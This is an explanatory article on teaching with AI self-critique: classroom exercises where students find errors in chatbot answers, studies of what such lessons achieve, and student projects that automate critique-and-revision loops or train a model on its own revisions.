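In *Spot the Error*, a University of Toronto class activity, the teacher of a third-year linguistics course brings in an imperfect AI answer to a question such as whether there is a critical period for learning a second language. Students work alone for three to five minutes to mark suspicious passages, then compare notes in groups for 10 to 15 minutes. They label each problem with its type, such as a wrong definition or a logical gap, and choose the three to five most important. After a class discussion, each student writes a reflection of 200 to 300 words.

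Monash University describes a similar workshop, in which groups criticise inaccurate ChatGPT answers on shared slides and students then reflect individually. In Fordham University's *Student Grading AI Responses*, students choose five important concepts from their course and ask a model to explain each one. They grade the explanations for accuracy, depth and use of sources, and hand in the full exchange. Carleton College's *AI Experimentation on Campus* describes a class on colour that corrects and adds nuance to ChatGPT's simple answer to a question about colour. The topic suits the activity because models repeat the readily available information about it, much of which is oversimplified or wrong.

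The Toronto and Monash activities use answers chosen for their faults, so students always have something to discuss. But students may learn to object to everything, much as a model does when told to find problems. Mixing in a few sound answers would prevent that. Fordham's version carries less of this risk because students choose the questions and may get good answers.

### A version on paper

A class without chatbots can do the exercise with printed transcripts. The teacher collects the first answers, critiques and revisions beforehand, then prints them without marking which answers are correct. Students read each transcript alone, discuss it in groups and decide whether to keep the first answer or accept the revision. The timings from Toronto should work too. The teacher then hands out the answer key, and students compare their scores with the scores they would have got by always keeping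 the first answer or always accepting the revision.

If students work on paper, nobody needs an account, and every group judges the same text, so differences between groups come from the students. The teacher can also include clear examples of each outcome. GPT-3.5's attempt at the yogurt problem would be a good example of a spoiled answer.

If a teacher picks transcripts to illustrate each outcome of self-critique, the set can't show how often revision helps, because the teacher decided how many examples of each outcome to include. To teach how often each outcome occurs, the teacher can print every transcript from a complete run or hand out the full counts afterwards.

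### Evidence on learning

No published study appears to have measured what students learn from asking a model to criticise and revise its own answers. Studies of related activities have had mixed results.

Dickey and colleagues ran the largest of them, with 220 students in an algorithms course. Each student spent half the semester solving the hardest problem in every homework and the other half grading ChatGPT's attempts at such problems. One problem was to find the longest roller coaster that a set of track pieces could make, and ChatGPT failed to sort the pieces first. Students graded ChatGPT's first attempt without prompting it further, so they never saw it criticise itself.

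The two groups did about equally well in exams. On the midterm, students who had been grading averaged 60.7 points out of 101 and students who had been solving averaged 61.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activity was also small, since each student graded only three solutions all semester, each worth a tenth of a homework assignment. The result suggests that such exercises don't hurt exam performance, but gives no sign that they help. Dickey and colleagues suggest asking for more than a diagnosis. Students could find the first invalid step, construct a case in which the answer fails, correct the answer and explain why the correction works. A pair could easily do this for one of its three questions.

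A French study found a clearer effect on behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, these pupils and a control group that had not attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Both groups were given suggested prompts, some of which left out necessary information.

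| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Clerc and colleagues could not assign the 116 pupils' existing classes at random, and they tested the pupils soon after the workshop, so they don't claim lasting learning. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru whose title reports that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

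Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI had almost no relation to their scores. Giving students new transcripts to judge is therefore a better test of whether the lesson worked than asking whether they feel more critical.

Islam and colleagues randomly assigned students to think before consulting the model, to evaluate its output afterwards, or to use it freely. Among the 42 who completed every survey, trust in the model at the end was lowest in the group that thought first and highest in the group that used it freely. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically clear. This supports having students answer first, but the survey measured how much they trusted the model, not whether their trust was justified. A student can trust the model less without judging its revisions any better, for example by rejecting them all, so a test of the lesson must include revisions that students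 should accept.

### Programming the loop

Students who can program can automate the copying and pasting and run hundreds of questions. The program should save every reply, run a fixed number of rounds, and use the answer key only for marking, not for deciding when to stop.

A high-school student, Eric Pan, did a project of this kind in a six-week summer programme at Boston University in 2022. Pan, Akyürek and Wijaya presented the results in a poster, *Critique Generation with Language Models for Code Generation and Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*. They wrote deliberately wrong solutions to 100 programming problems and 100 mathematics problems, and asked Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, to critique them. The critiques were helpful more often than not, but Codex also tended to ignore errors. Every solution was wrong, so the test couldn't show how often Codex would object to a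 correct one.

In a second experiment, Codex criticised its own solutions. Whenever the verdict was negative, the program discarded the solution and generated a new one, up to eight times. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 71.0% on 427 programming problems and from 55.8% to 60.8% on 400 mathematics problems, which is about 20 more problems solved in each set. The poster doesn't report how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong, or compare the loop with a vote among several solutions. A class could repeat the project and add that count and that comparison.

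Pan and colleagues also give a formula for accuracy after *n* rounds:

$$A_n=x_nP+(1-x_n)A_0$$

Here *A*₀ is the accuracy of a single attempt, *x*ₙ is the share of solutions that the critic has approved, and *P* is its precision, the share of approved solutions that are right. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems, and its critic approves 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. The critic approves 78% of all solutions, and 69% of those are right. Replacing the rejected solutions once raises accuracy to 67%, and further rounds cannot raise it above 69%. These figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that new solutions to the problems with rejected solutions are right as often as solutions in general, and those problems are probably harder than average.

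### Training on the revisions

The most ambitious version is to train a model on its own revisions. Xue Zhang did this in 2026 for the Stanford course project mentioned earlier, which tested whether cleaner training text would keep Llama 3-8B from collapsing into repetition. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated sentences, emojis and broken fragments, with instructions to keep the meaning and never turn a refusal into an acceptance or the reverse. GPT-4o-mini cleaned the revisions for the first stage of training, then the pairs of answers for the second.

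By the end of the second stage, the model favoured the judge's preferred answer in 67.6% of pairs, up from 31.6% early in the run. The model was learning the comparisons, but it may still have been repeating itself, because a model can learn to favour the better of two answers and still end its own answers in a loop. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and repetition on new requests but did not run them.

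Zhang published the trained models, so another class could run the missing tests. The repetition test needs no AI judge. It counts the runs of *n* consecutive words in an answer and calculates

$$\text{repetition}=1-\frac{\text{number of different runs}}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

"Have a great day! Have a great day!" contains seven two-word runs, four of them distinct, so its score is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. The training used eight powerful graphics processors, which few schools have, but students can calculate this score for any model's answers on an ordinary computer.
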